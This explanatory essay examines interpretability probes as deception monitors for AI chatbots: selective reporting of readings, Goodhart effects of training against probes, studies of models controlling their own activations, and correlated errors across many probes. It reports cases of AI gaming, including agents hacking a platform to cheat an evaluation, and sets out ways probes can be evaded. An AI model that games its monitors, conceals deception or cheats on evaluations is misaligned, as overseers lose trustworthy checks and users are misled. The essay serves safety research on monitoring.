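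There is stronger evidence that an accurate display can create misplaced trust, but it comes from a study of a classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a program for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a classifier that used both, along with three simplified explanations of it. Each explanation matched the classifier's predictions in 97 to 99 per cent of cases.

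Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1 per cent said yes, as did 10 per cent of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left these out, 70 per cent said yes. When it left them out but mentioned previous time in jail and missed court dates, which the students considered relevant, 88 per cent said yes. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference between 9 and 88 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

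An explanation can match a classifier this closely without naming race because other facts correlate with race. In the extreme case, suppose a permitted fact about a defendant and a forbidden one always have the same value, and the classifier uses only the forbidden one. An explanation that names only the permitted fact will match every decision and still hide the classifier's use of the forbidden one. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

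Six other students could explore different explanations of the same classifier, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result fits with TalkTuner, where people discovered biases by changing a setting and comparing the answers. In these studies, people seem to have judged better when they could ask their own questions, while a fixed display mostly affected how much they liked or trusted the system. A "Deception: low" panel is also a fixed display, so it may have the same effect.

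### Would a selected reading still be better than none?

Defenders of dashboards reply that instruments don't have to be perfect. Chen and colleagues point out that early fuel gauges swung wildly as the car moved but still showed drivers whether they had any fuel. Viégas and Wattenberg similarly note that nearby cars sometimes appear to jump between lanes on a Tesla's screen, which reminds the driver that the system can be wrong.

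This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban imperfect lenses, but it works less well for a lens chosen for its low readings. Drivers learn to be careful with a fuel gauge that errs in both directions, whereas they end up stranded if their gauge always errs towards "full". The travel company's panel would also err in one direction, showing "low" nearly all the time.

Even so, customers can learn something from the selected lens. If it flags an answer, there is a 90 per cent chance that the answer is deceptive, and the customer should certainly look elsewhere. If it gives a "low" reading, the chance falls only from 6 per cent to about 4.3 per cent (42 in 980). With the 14 per cent lens, it would fall to 0.7 per cent (6 in 860). A flag from the company's chosen lens is therefore useful, but a "low" reading, which is what most customers will see, gives very little reassurance.

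### Limiting the choice

The obvious remedy is for the company to publish all five readings, along with each lens's threshold and its rates of misses and false alarms. Customers could then see that the answer lies somewhere between 2 and 14 per cent, and that the 2 per cent lens misses most deception. Karny and colleagues suggest a standard disclosure for chatbots, similar to a nutritional label. The comparison holds as long as somebody other than the company decides what the label must include, because a company that chose for itself would probably leave out unfavourable measurements.

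Disclosure has limits. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with a system's code and training data may be unable to say that a particular choice was wrong, because many choices are reasonable. They also argue that checking these choices takes a lot of skilled work. Disclosure also depends on the company reporting how many lenses it tried, because an outsider who sees one published lens can't tell whether the company tried four others.

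Choosing the lens before seeing any readings would deal with much of this. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and then use probes made for those kinds. If the travel company announces in advance that it will look for concealed prices, it can't easily switch to a lens for outright lies when the results disappoint. A company that had already seen the readings could use the same advice as an excuse, by claiming that outright lies were its main concern all along.

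Someone outside the company could also choose the lens. If a regulator drew one of the five at random, the published reading would average 6.8 per cent, and the company would have only a one-in-five chance of getting the lens it prefers. The company could still decide which five lenses went into the draw, so the regulator would want to add some of its own.

Bordt and colleagues would go further and tell the examiner to ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. This is good advice for fares, because a regulator with the price list could ask the chatbot 1,000 questions and count the misleading answers without using a lens. Lenses are more useful where no such list exists, or where the chatbot might behave differently with an examiner than with a customer.

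Developers already disclose some of their choices in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered all fourteen vectors used to reduce the model's suspicion that it was being tested, not only the most striking one. In 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview had sections on emotion probes and on measuring suspicion of testing that the model doesn't state. *Emotion Probes*, a page of outside notes on the card, lists the evidence for those probes, including that their readings correlate with behaviour in varied settings.

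Another page of the notes, *White-Box Interpretability*, mentions a 99th-percentile threshold for flagging training transcripts, which is a reasonable way to find the strangest ones for people to read. But if the percentile is calculated from those same transcripts, the system will flag about 1 per cent of them however common misconduct is. A provider that quoted this figure as its rate of misconduct would mislead users, because the figure is set by the threshold.

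The notes also report that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. A company that displayed "Mood: positive" on a panel might therefore reassure customers when destructive actions are more likely. A customer booking a flight is unlikely to find this out, unlike a researcher who reads the system card.

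Anthropic's plans for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, show how disclosure can lead a provider to drop hidden safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic intended in a narrow set of cases to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI, by means such as steering vectors and altered prompts. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced the plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model, a revision recorded in the system card's change log. The critics knew about the hidden steering because the card described it, whereas a user who encountered it would have seen only a less helpful answer.

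## What happens when a model is trained or selected on a lens reading

The travel company could publish every reading, with error rates, and still be misled by its lens. Suppose its staff make many versions of the chatbot and release whichever gets the best reading. Measures tend to become less trustworthy when people use them to make such choices. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

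*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, divides Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A lens reading can fail in all four ways, and regressional failure requires neither bad intent nor training.

### Picking the best of a thousand

In the regressional form, anyone who selects for a high value of an imperfect measure also selects for errors in its favour. Suppose the travel company makes 1,000 versions of its chatbot by varying the instructions and adding small amounts of training. It scores each with an honesty lens, on which higher is better:

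reading = trait + noise

The trait is how honest the version really is, and the noise is the lens's error. Let the two be independent, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The readings have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, so the best reading averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because the trait and the noise have equal spread, each accounts for half of a reading on average:

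expected trait = reading × 1 / (1 + 1) = 4.6 / 2 = 2.3

If the company could see honesty itself, it would pick a version at about 3.2. It ends up with a chatbot well above average, though not the best available, and a reading twice as good as the chatbot deserves. The overstatement grows with the number of versions tried:

| Versions tried | Best reading | Expected trait of that version | Best trait available |
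|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A more accurate lens helps. If the noise had half the spread, the best of 1,000 readings would be about 3.6 and the expected trait would be about 2.9.

The company could also test the winner again on new conversations. If the noise came from the particular conversations in the first test, the second reading should be about 2.3, and the drop wouldn't mean that the chatbot had got worse. But if the noise is a lasting quirk of that version, such as a cheerful tone that the lens wrongly registers as honesty, the second reading would be 4.6 again and would seem to confirm the first.

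A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That is a fair point, because the relationship between reading and honesty doesn't collapse in this example. Each extra point of reading still predicts half a point more honesty after selection, so a company that knew how noisy its lens was could correct the winner's reading by halving it. No such simple correction works for the other forms.

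### When the reading and the trait come apart

In the extremal form, selection picks out unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose one version in a hundred ends every reply with a long legal notice. The data used to build the lens included no such notices, and the lens adds 10 points for them, though they have nothing to do with honesty. About ten of the 1,000 versions will do this, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Its reading will be about 12, but its expected honesty will be only about 1.1, because it is in effect the best of ten, and the company would have done about as well by trying ten ordinary versions.

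The causal form arises when the person using the measure intervenes and breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. The company might subtract the deception vector from the chatbot's activations and then point to the lower reading. The subtraction guarantees a lower reading, but the chatbot may still tell customers that there is no cheaper fare.

The adversarial form involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. A contractor who earns a bonus for low deception readings has a reason to look for deception the lens misses, and outsiders can sometimes lower a reading with specially written inputs. The adversary can also be an AI system. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The agents wanted a better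 test score, and a model whose reward depends on a lens reading could have a similar reason to game that reading.

### How much pressure the lens is under

Choosing among finished models puts limited pressure on a lens. Picking one version from 1,000 uses about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Training also didn't use the lens, so a version that exploits a flaw in the lens does so by chance.

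Developers can instead use a lens to find a fault and then fix the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their autoencoder's descriptions led them to the badly translated examples behind Claude's unexpected Russian, and they checked their findings with independent methods. The lens was needed only to locate the examples, since anyone who read them could see that English questions had been paired with non-English answers.

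Goodfire has done similar work with open models from the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples used in preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. It then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability.

If developers repeat this approach until the lens finds nothing, they still select to some extent for faults the lens can't detect. Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, and the lens can detect 80 of them. After developers fix those 80, the chatbot is much better, but the lens finds nothing even though 20 faults remain. Developers should therefore use another method to look for further faults.

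The pressure is greatest when the reading is part of the training objective:

reward = usefulness − λ × deception reading

The number λ sets how much the reading counts. Each round of training starts from the result of the last, so if a small change in the activations lowers the reading without making the chatbot more honest, training can keep that change and build on it. A company choosing among finished versions can only select such a change if one of the versions already has it.

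The effect also depends on how training uses the reading. One method works back through the probe to calculate how each activation affects its score, then adjusts the weights accordingly, which is a very direct way to move activations off the probe's direction. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, so training can only find what lowers the reading by trial and error. Some safety researchers expect trial and error to leave the probe more reliable, while others suspect it would find changes that mislead other probes too.

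### The case for using lenses in training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers train models largely by guesswork. They choose data, train on it, test the result and try again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to watch and control this learning as it happens, an approach it calls intentional design.

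Goodfire's main example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it pirate speech. Goodfire splits the training update into parts by measuring how far it points along each sparse autoencoder feature, weighted by how active that feature is. If a developer can see which part concerns arithmetic and which concerns pirates, they could, in principle, keep only the arithmetic part.

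The obvious way to do this is to delete the pirate direction from every update. Goodfire warns that this "will eventually fail", because the model finds a new way to express the concept. A small example shows why. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and

pirate talk = first number + 0.2 × second number

An ordinary training step adds (1, 0.2) to the activation, which raises pirate talk by 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04. If the developer deletes the first part, the step adds only (0, 0.2) and pirate talk rises by 0.04, so the model learns the habit 26 times more slowly. After 26 of these steps, it talks as much like a pirate as it would have after one ordinary step, but a lens that reads only the first number shows no change, so the developer can no longer use it to detect the habit.

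Goodfire therefore recommends methods that don't work against what the model learns from the data, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". It reports reducing hallucinations with one such method, which uses a probe on a frozen copy of the model to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model in training generates an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe measures the frozen copy's activations. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training. Goodfire was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

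The frozen copy probably helps because the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its activations. If the travel company used this method, a shift from (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4) inside its chatbot would not affect the reward, because the frozen copy would respond to "There is no cheaper fare" as before. The chatbot could still learn evasive wording that the frozen copy's probe scores as honest, but this kind of gaming is easier to catch because people can read the wording.

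Hallucinations may be an easier target than deception. A chatbot rewarded partly for ticket sales gains by hiding a cheap fare, so penalizing the deception reading conflicts with the rest of its training. Training generally favors the easiest way to raise the reward. If describing the fares well is an easier way to sell tickets than misleading customers, even a mediocre lens might be enough to make training favor honesty. But if hiding the cheap fare brings more reward, the lens has to withstand that entire incentive, and the company would do better to change the sales reward first.

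### The case for keeping them out

Opponents of training on lens readings want to use lenses only to test finished models, and some call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". Developers who train a model on its answers can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the activations. Once they have also trained on the activations, they have no obvious check left. A low deception reading might then mean that the model is honest, or that the lens no longer detects its deception.

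Goodfire accepts that this is "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before release can be slower and use more. Developers might train with sparse autoencoders, then test with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and with AI agents that investigate a model at length. But Goodfire points out that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different the two sets can be. It describes all these solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

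Supporters of research on these methods also argue that every training signal is an imperfect measure of what developers want, so rejecting activations in favor of answers should rest on evidence rather than a taboo. This is a reasonable argument for experiments on small models. They further argue that lenses aren't yet reliable enough as tests for anyone to lose much by spoiling them. This argument is weaker, because a lens that is too unreliable to test a model for deception is also a poor signal for training it to be honest.

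How a developer trains against a probe may matter more than whether they do it at all. If the probe stays fixed, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards and find the concept again. Some researchers are more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Each new probe finds the concept wherever it has moved in the activations, and training then pushes it away again. This could eventually produce a model in which no simple probe finds the concept.

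The travel company can avoid most of this trouble because it has a price list. It can reward the chatbot for accurate answers about fares and keep the deception lens as a separate check. Developers are most tempted to train on a lens when they have nothing like a price list to check answers against, but without one they would also struggle to notice that the lens had stopped working.

Accounts from two leading developers in late 2026 mostly concern using lenses to check models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work with more immediate uses, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team wants to catch such behaviour during training as well as after release. A team that catches a fault during training could respond by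 repairing the data or by penalising the model, and that choice affects how long the lens stays useful.

Lindsey also argues for protecting lenses because an intact lens becomes more valuable as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

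OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four organisations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Goodfire promotes lenses as a training tool and also tests models for others, so its advice to keep training tools separate from testing tools applies to its own work.

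### Whether a model can shift its own readings

A model could also change a reading by altering its own activations. In Lindsey's earlier experiments, Claude models could do this to some extent when told to think about a concept. Two studies from 2026 measured this ability in open models and reached rather different conclusions.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) tested 25 models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied out a neutral sentence while instructed to think about something unrelated, such as bread. The researchers measured how far the model's activations lay along a "bread" direction as it wrote. The copied sentence was the same whatever the instruction, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

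Every model could strengthen a concept on request, and nearly all could adjust its intensity. When they were told to think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, their readings generally rose with the number. They could also concentrate the concept in one part of the sentence, most reliably the end. The effect was strongest on punctuation and small words like "the", perhaps because these tokens carry little information and leave room for the concept.

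The control was also coarse because no model could confine the change to a particular layer when asked to, and the effects mostly appeared in the deeper half of the network. Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures, including the ability to target a layer, into a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control). The models scored between 0.06 and 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest, and in most families the newer models seemed to score lower.

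The models could still control a concept while doing a difficult task. In one test, Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while thinking about a given concept. As the problems got harder, its accuracy fell from 96 to 11 per cent, but its control of the concept declined only slightly. On the hardest problems, however, the effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Thinking about the concept didn't make its answers less accurate.

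Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. In neurofeedback, people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In the language model version, the model writes a sentence, receives a score calculated from its activations, and tries to raise or lower the score on the next turn. The researchers used 42 scores, most with no plain meaning so that the models couldn't easily guess which words would help.

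When the models chose their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by 11. Baldelli and colleagues also had one model write sentences while the score came from another model's activations. The writers moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, although they had no access to those models' activations. They had apparently learned from the feedback which kinds of sentence scored well, so the shifts in the models' own scores are not strong evidence of self-control.

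To rule this out, the researchers kept the sentence the same, so that a model could succeed only by processing the same words differently. They also ran sessions with random scores for comparison. Seven of the ten models then showed no control over the score. In the other three, the scores for "raise it" and "lower it" ended up at most 2 points apart. Telling the models how the researchers calculated the score rarely helped.

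This explains a conflict between two earlier studies. In one, researchers gave models labelled examples, asked them to write a sentence that would get a particular label, and found that the models could. Researchers in the other objected that models could learn the pattern from the examples alone, so they used a fixed sentence instead and found no reliable control. Baldelli and colleagues' results support the objection, though a few models still showed a little control.

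The two 2026 studies gave models different tasks, which helps reconcile their results. Kowalski and colleagues named the concept to represent, such as "bread", in the model's instructions. Baldelli and colleagues mostly gave models a number with no obvious meaning, and the models had to discover what changed it. A model may be able to do the first task and not the second, much as a person can think of bread on request but can't deliberately raise the activity of a particular patch of brain. The travel chatbot would be closer to the first case if it inferred that the panel measured deception. Kowalski and colleagues found that models can sometimes conceal a concept from a probe, but none of the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested learned to lower a safety monitor's score.

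An effect of 2 points is much smaller than the effect selection can have. On Baldelli and colleagues' scale, 100 points cover the middle 98 per cent of ordinary sentences. If scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21 points, so 2 points is roughly a tenth of one. In the example with 1,000 versions, the winning reading had an error of 2.3, or about 1.6 standard deviations of the readings, which would be 35 points on this scale. The comparison is rough because the example's noise level is invented. Still, a company concerned that its chatbot is deliberately manipulating the panel should probably look first at how it chose the chatbot.

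The studies also disagree about how results vary with model size and age. Kowalski and colleagues found no link between scores and size, and newer models mostly scored lower. In Baldelli and colleagues' study, the three models that showed some control were all recent and had 27 to 31 billion parameters, while smaller models from two of the same families showed none. Ten models are too few to settle this, and neither study covers the largest closed models.

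Kowalski and colleagues found that the ability grows during training. They tested two Olmo models at different stages. The score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.38 at the end of training on text prediction, and to about 0.40 and 0.42 after the models were trained to act as assistants. None of this training rewarded the models for controlling their activations, but a training objective that included a lens reading could do so directly.

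## Whether many independent lenses are harder to game than one set

Training that lowers one deception reading won't necessarily lower another. If the travel chatbot has learned to avoid the company's lens, a lens that somebody else built from different examples might still catch it. This is the hope behind HatCat's *Fractal Transparency Web*, whose argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model, or whoever trains it, can learn to avoid any one set of lenses.
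2. Each further lens adds to what must be avoided.
3. People with different perspectives build different lenses.
4. So a large and varied collection of lenses is harder to game than one official set.

Possum Hodgkin created HatCat and put its code in the public domain. The project promises that failures will be easier to see, but doesn't promise safety. Its website presents the argument without supporting experiments or data.

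The first premise is well supported. The second is true only in a weak sense, because a copy of an existing lens adds nothing. The third is about people, but different people can build lenses that fail in the same places. The conclusion therefore depends on the unstated premise that the lenses' errors are largely independent.

### What independence would be worth

Suppose ten people each build a deception lens, and each lens misses 20 per cent of deceptive answers. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one lens makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all ten miss the same answer is

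0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten people had the same AI model write their examples, and it never wrote one in which somebody deceives by leaving something out. If 5 per cent of deceptive answers are of that kind, all ten lenses miss them. Each lens still misses 20 per cent overall, so outside this shared blind spot it misses 15 out of 95, or about 15.8 per cent. The chance that n lenses all miss is then

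0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ

| Lenses | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

With ten lenses, the shared blind spot makes a joint miss about half a million times more likely. Testing each lens separately wouldn't reveal this, because each has a 20 per cent miss rate in both columns. Even with the blind spot, the second and third lenses are well worth having, but the fourth to the tenth add almost nothing.

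Nobody could confirm a figure like one in ten million by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher, a tester would need about 30 million deceptive answers with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to claims about safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

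A shared example generator is only one possible common cause. All lenses for the travel chatbot read the same model, and many may read the same layer. They may also start from the same ontology, as HatCat's do. Their builders may have the same idea of deception, for instance that it requires a false statement. Ten volunteers who followed HatCat's standard recipe would share most of these causes.

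### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. The method's appeal depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

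Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes one-off faults more easily than common ones. If that also holds for lenses, a library that tests each lens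 before accepting it could end up with good lenses that share blind spots.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is more useful than either side's account because it repeated the experiment, giving the same task to AI coding agents. Of their programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In later testing, two or more of these failed together on 429 tests in a million, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents and in different programming languages made this mistake.

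Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Those 419 failures probably come from groups in which at least two programs had the circle mistake, since a vote can't correct an error that the majority makes. Knight and Leveson had warned that their result didn't prove the method doesn't work, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

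### How much language models and probes have in common

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same system, so they all repeat its errors. Using different systems may help less than expected, because those systems can share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

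Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If every firm ranked people independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, so variety helped a lot, but far less than independence would have.

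A simple formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine AI judges from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

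Human panels did better by the same measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These results give some support to HatCat's emphasis on human perspectives, provided that the humans don't all use the same model to write their examples.

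Those judges and forecasters produced text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared errors among probes, using 15 open models. They paired truth probes on different models and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. If the probes' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

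For difference-of-means probes, the average correlation between errors was 0.28. At that correlation, two lenses that each miss 20 per cent of cases would both miss about 8.5 per cent (0.04 + 0.28 × 0.16), roughly twice the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation for the models' own answers was 0.25, so reading activations didn't make the errors more independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent.

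Lenses on the travel chatbot would all read one model, so they probably share more errors than probes on different models do. Their builders would gain little from collecting separate samples of the same kind of data. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of their data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other. A more sophisticated type of probe may not provide much of an independent check either. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several types on collections of text they weren't trained on, and the results depended far more on the collection than on the type of probe.

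Defining the concept differently seems to matter more, as the wording of the instructions did in the study by Natarajan and colleagues. On one collection, in which models under pressure contradicted facts they knew, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe built for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. That score is still weak, but it shows that a builder with a different idea of deception can catch cases that the standard probe ranks the wrong way round. Because wording matters so much, ten builders who all keep the standard instructions will gain little by varying everything else.

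### When training looks for the gap

The miss rates so far are for answers that were not selected to evade the lenses, but gaming selects for answers that do. If all ten lenses miss the same 5 per cent of deceptive answers, the flaw is modest as long as deceptive answers fall into that group at random. But if training rewards the travel chatbot for low readings on all ten lenses, it may learn to deceive mainly by leaving things out, and then all ten will miss most of its deception.

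In HatCat's favour, deception that every lens misses is harder to find when there is less of it. With enough varied lenses, mentioning the cheaper fare could become an easier way to earn the reward than finding such deception. Adding lenses helps here only if they catch deception that the others miss.

Selection among finished chatbots has the same limit. According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, averaging J evaluators, each with an error variance of σ² and an average error correlation of ρ, leaves an error variance of

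σ² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

In the earlier example with 1,000 chatbots and one noisy lens, the winner's expected honesty was 2.3, while the most honest chatbot's was about 3.2. Averaging ten independent lenses would raise the winner's expected honesty to about 3.1. If the lenses' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average error would be 0.37, and the winner's expected honesty would be about 2.8. Adding a thousand more such lenses would raise it by less than 0.1.

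The company couldn't discover the problem by checking whether its lenses disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If a cheerful tone raises every lens's honesty reading, the readings look just as they would if cheerful chatbots really were more honest. The company would need evidence from outside the lenses, such as its price list.

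Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this for factual claims. They gave two probes a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both probes accept both statements, they must share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing which statement is true. But if both probes accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look correct. Such cases made up 23 to 73 per cent of the probes' shared errors on three of the four collections tested.

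Two experiments trained models against one probe or several. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against fixed probes improved the readings, but the unwanted behaviour continued. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, behaviour did improve, and new probes could still detect the concept afterwards, which should ease the worry that repeated retraining hides it. The number of probes mattered little in either case, which is evidence against relying on quantity. However, the probes all came from the same labelled data, so the result is weaker evidence about lenses built by people with different ideas.

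Wehner and Fritz (2025) found a result more favourable to large sets in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They used either one probe or ten to pick the less toxic of a small model's answers, trained the model to prefer those answers, and then tested how well held-out probes could detect toxicity. The held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.938 after training with one probe and 0.994 after training with ten. The model was about equally toxic in both cases, so training with ten probes left toxicity easier to detect but did not reduce it further. They ran each condition only once, and ten probes had no clear advantage with a second training method. They conclude that large sets are mostly unnecessary when developers can train new probes afterwards.

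### False alarms and voting rules

More lenses also mean more false alarms. If ten independent lenses each give a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean texts, the share of clean texts that at least one lens flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If each of 8,000 lenses has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a clean text sets off eight false alarms on average, and only about one clean text in 3,000 sets off none. For the whole set to flag just 1 per cent of clean texts, each lens would need a false alarm rate of about one in 800,000. Most concepts in a set as large as HatCat's would never count as a warning, but even a few hundred warning lenses would cause the same problem.

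The travel company could require more than one lens to flag an answer. The table below compares three rules for ten deception lenses, each missing 20 per cent of deceptive answers and falsely flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The "shared" columns include the 5 per cent blind spot described earlier. They also assume that 0.5 per cent of honest answers set off all ten lenses, as the bedtime story would if everyone had trained their lenses on spy stories.

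| Alarm if | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lens fires | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| At least two fire | 0.0004% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A majority (six) fires | 3.3% | 6.2% | almost none | 0.5% |

Requiring two lenses to agree works best here. It removes most of the false alarms and adds almost no misses, even when the lenses share errors. Majority voting misses somewhat more but is still far better than a single lens.

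The table assumes that all ten lenses detect the same thing. If nine detect outright lies and one detects concealed prices, a majority vote will miss the chatbot's deception because only one lens detects it. The company could instead group the lenses by kind of deception, take a vote within each group, and raise the alarm if any group's vote indicates deception. Natarajan and colleagues also suggest combining specialised probes.

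Weighted voting gives the more accurate lenses more influence. Kohli tried it on the AI judges, along with a standard method for estimating each judge's errors. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. The best single judge did about as well as the full panel or better. Weights can also reduce the influence of lenses that nearly duplicate each other, but no weighting removes an error that all the lenses share. Weighting also gives whoever sets the weights another way to make the panel read "low".

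### Publishing lenses or holding them back

HatCat's approach relies on openness. When a builder publishes a lens, outsiders can measure its errors, look for blind spots it shares with other lenses and notice if a provider swaps it for another. But anyone who has the lens and the model can also work out how to lower the reading. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their methods could help someone train a model whose deception is harder to detect. Withholding a lens makes it harder to game, but outsiders then have to trust that it is accurate.

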